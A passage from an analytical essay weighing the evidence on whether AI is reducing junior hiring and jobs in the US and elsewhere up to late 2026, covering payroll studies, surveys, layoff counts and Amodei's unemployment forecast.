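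Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's method with the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires. They found the same pattern in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. The two teams' results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use professional profiles and job advertisements and identify juniors by role, whereas the ADP analysis uses payrolls and identifies them by age.

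They respond on timing that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterwards. So Deming can be right that the decline began before ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why it continued for more than three years.

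Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* blames interest rates, which rose sharply from March 2022. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the 18-point difference almost unchanged. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

AI and remote work may also have reinforced each other. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, perhaps because they had already split junior jobs into separate tasks they could assign in writing. If the two did reinforce each other, it may not be possible to clearly separate their effects on the decline.

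Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had wrongly predicted that firms would expect to increase their hiring of experienced staff. They also asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or called for judgement. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work called for judgement. The survey measured intentions rather than actual hiring, but remote work can't explain why the type of task made a difference.

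### Why the studies can all be right

Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. According to Rost and Stephany's summary, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* compared five measures of exposure to AI and found no clear signs of disruption. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

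| Study | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment by age and occupation, mostly at larger American firms | Jobs at new and small firms |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior hiring in four countries | Whether total employment fell |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent American graduates | Graduates who take other work or return to study |
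| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours of Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 | People whom firms never hired, and later effects |

Employment in exposed jobs can fall behind employment in other jobs without anyone becoming unemployed. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Exposed jobs now employ 90 people and the others 110. By the method behind the 19% figure, exposed employment is 18% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other jobs, yet everybody still has a job. The method counts each move twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

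Moves like these can't fully explain the ADP data. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell about 2% while overall employment grew about 6%, so young people did worse even after gains in less exposed jobs. But the example shows how Brynjolfsson and colleagues could find a large gap while Fairlie and Wu find no significant rise in unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed.

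Government surveys can also miss people who have never had a job. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a study of American survey data, found that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. The study also found that employment fell among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose.

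That finding weakens the argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* that AI is probably not the cause of rising unemployment among young people, since it has risen for those with and without degrees. This argument assumes that AI mostly threatens graduates, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in occupations with few graduates, such as office and customer service work.

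The Danish result is compatible with a decline in American hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly studied people who already had jobs, and in the American data, workers like these have largely kept theirs. The Danish surveys were also early, and if firms are slow to adopt new technology, a null result from 2024 doesn't rule out an effect in 2026.

International evidence is mixed on whether beginners suffer most. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones. They also cite German research attributing most of the weakness in youth employment to the country's recession.

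### The American labour market at the end of 2026

The newest official figures, published on 4 December 2026, show little hiring and little firing in the American economy. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the government lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. But unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and that there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October.

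Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because the workforce is shrinking, as more people retire and the government restricts immigration. Economists think the United States now needs zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. The low unemployment rate is therefore good evidence against mass job loss, but much weaker evidence that employers want more workers. The Straits Times adds that young Americans "have virtually been locked out of the labour market".

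AI is also creating jobs, though not for the office workers it might replace. The US economy added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Over those ten months, construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000, partly because companies are building data centres, and those jobs could disappear when the building stops.

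### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, 28% of the month's total. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, about 21% of all cuts in that period. The 11-month figure is 160% higher than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Total announced cuts for the same months fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

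Critics suspect that some companies blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. A company with falling sales has a reason to do this, because investors may prefer to hear about efficiency. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that the labour data don't support the employers' explanation. It also reports advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that a plan for cuts should name the work that AI changes. A company that can't say which tasks AI has taken over probably hasn't replaced anyone with it yet.

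The monthly figures give some support to the suspicion. Cuts attributed to AI in November were more than 16 times October's, a bigger jump than one month's progress in AI could explain. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that employers were citing AI again after three months of few mentions, and that they now included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. But a few large announcements can make the count jump even if all of them are sincere. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Because such cuts are planned over several years, they are weak evidence of what AI can already do.

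Payroll data give a better reason to doubt that AI is driving many layoffs. If it were, young workers in jobs exposed to AI should have been losing them faster, and through June 2026 they weren't. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

Some companies probably exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, but the evidence doesn't show how many. Researchers could check whether companies that blamed AI had been using it heavily in the affected departments, and whether they later hired people back to do the same work. The count can also be too low, because some companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, and those that stop hiring beginners have no cuts to announce. The 142,393 jobs are only about 0.09% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls.

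### Amodei's forecast and the distraction argument

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%. The five-year period ends in May 2030, so the forecast could still prove correct, but the overall unemployment rate shows no sign of that so far.

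The figures for young workers are closer to what Amodei described. The gap in exposed jobs grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months to June 2026. At four points every 11 months, it would reach 50% around mid-2033. This comparison is generous to him, because the gap partly reflects growth in other jobs and may not all be due to AI. The decline would have to speed up a lot for his forecast to come true on time. He expects AI to improve quickly, however, so he could reply that the projection shouldn't be a straight line.

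His warning also counts against the distraction argument, because he drew attention to job loss by talking about how capable AI would become. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a news report of his warning when explaining why people worry about entry-level workers. Talk of AGI and concern about present job loss often come from the same people and appear in the same articles, so one is less likely to crowd out the other than it is with misinformation.

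Critics can answer that talk of AGI draws attention to the wrong part of the problem. If people expect machines to do all work, they will argue about how to support a population without jobs. AI researchers' combined forecast put that point at 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the next one, but workers now have more ordinary disputes with their employers. When AI lets a team do 30% more work, somebody has to decide whether the gain goes into wages, profits or lower prices. An employer can use software to monitor staff closely, or mention AI during pay negotiations to make them afraid to ask for more, even if AI couldn't replace them. California's law on firing decisions made by AI alone covers only a small part of these disputes.

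The evidence on pay is limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay in every age group grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Weaker bargaining power could explain the slower growth, but so could many other things. The data also exclude bonuses and shares.

A forecast of mass unemployment may also hide present harm by leading people to watch the unemployment rate. Anyone waiting for it to reach 10% will see 4.0% and conclude that AI has had no effect yet. The best evidence of harm concerns people whom firms didn't hire, who are easy to overlook because they have no employer, union or layoff notice. Nobody has tested whether Amodei's warning made legislators more or less attentive to these people.

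The distraction argument also depends on present harms being more certain than anything AGI might do. Young people are having well-documented difficulty finding office work, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. A tax on automation would make little sense if remote work turned out to be the main cause, but support for apprenticeships would make sense either way, because both explanations imply that firms have become less willing to train beginners. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still want if AI does the tasks that juniors used to learn from. A shortage of experienced workers would take years to appear, and by then it would be too late to train the people firms are turning away now.
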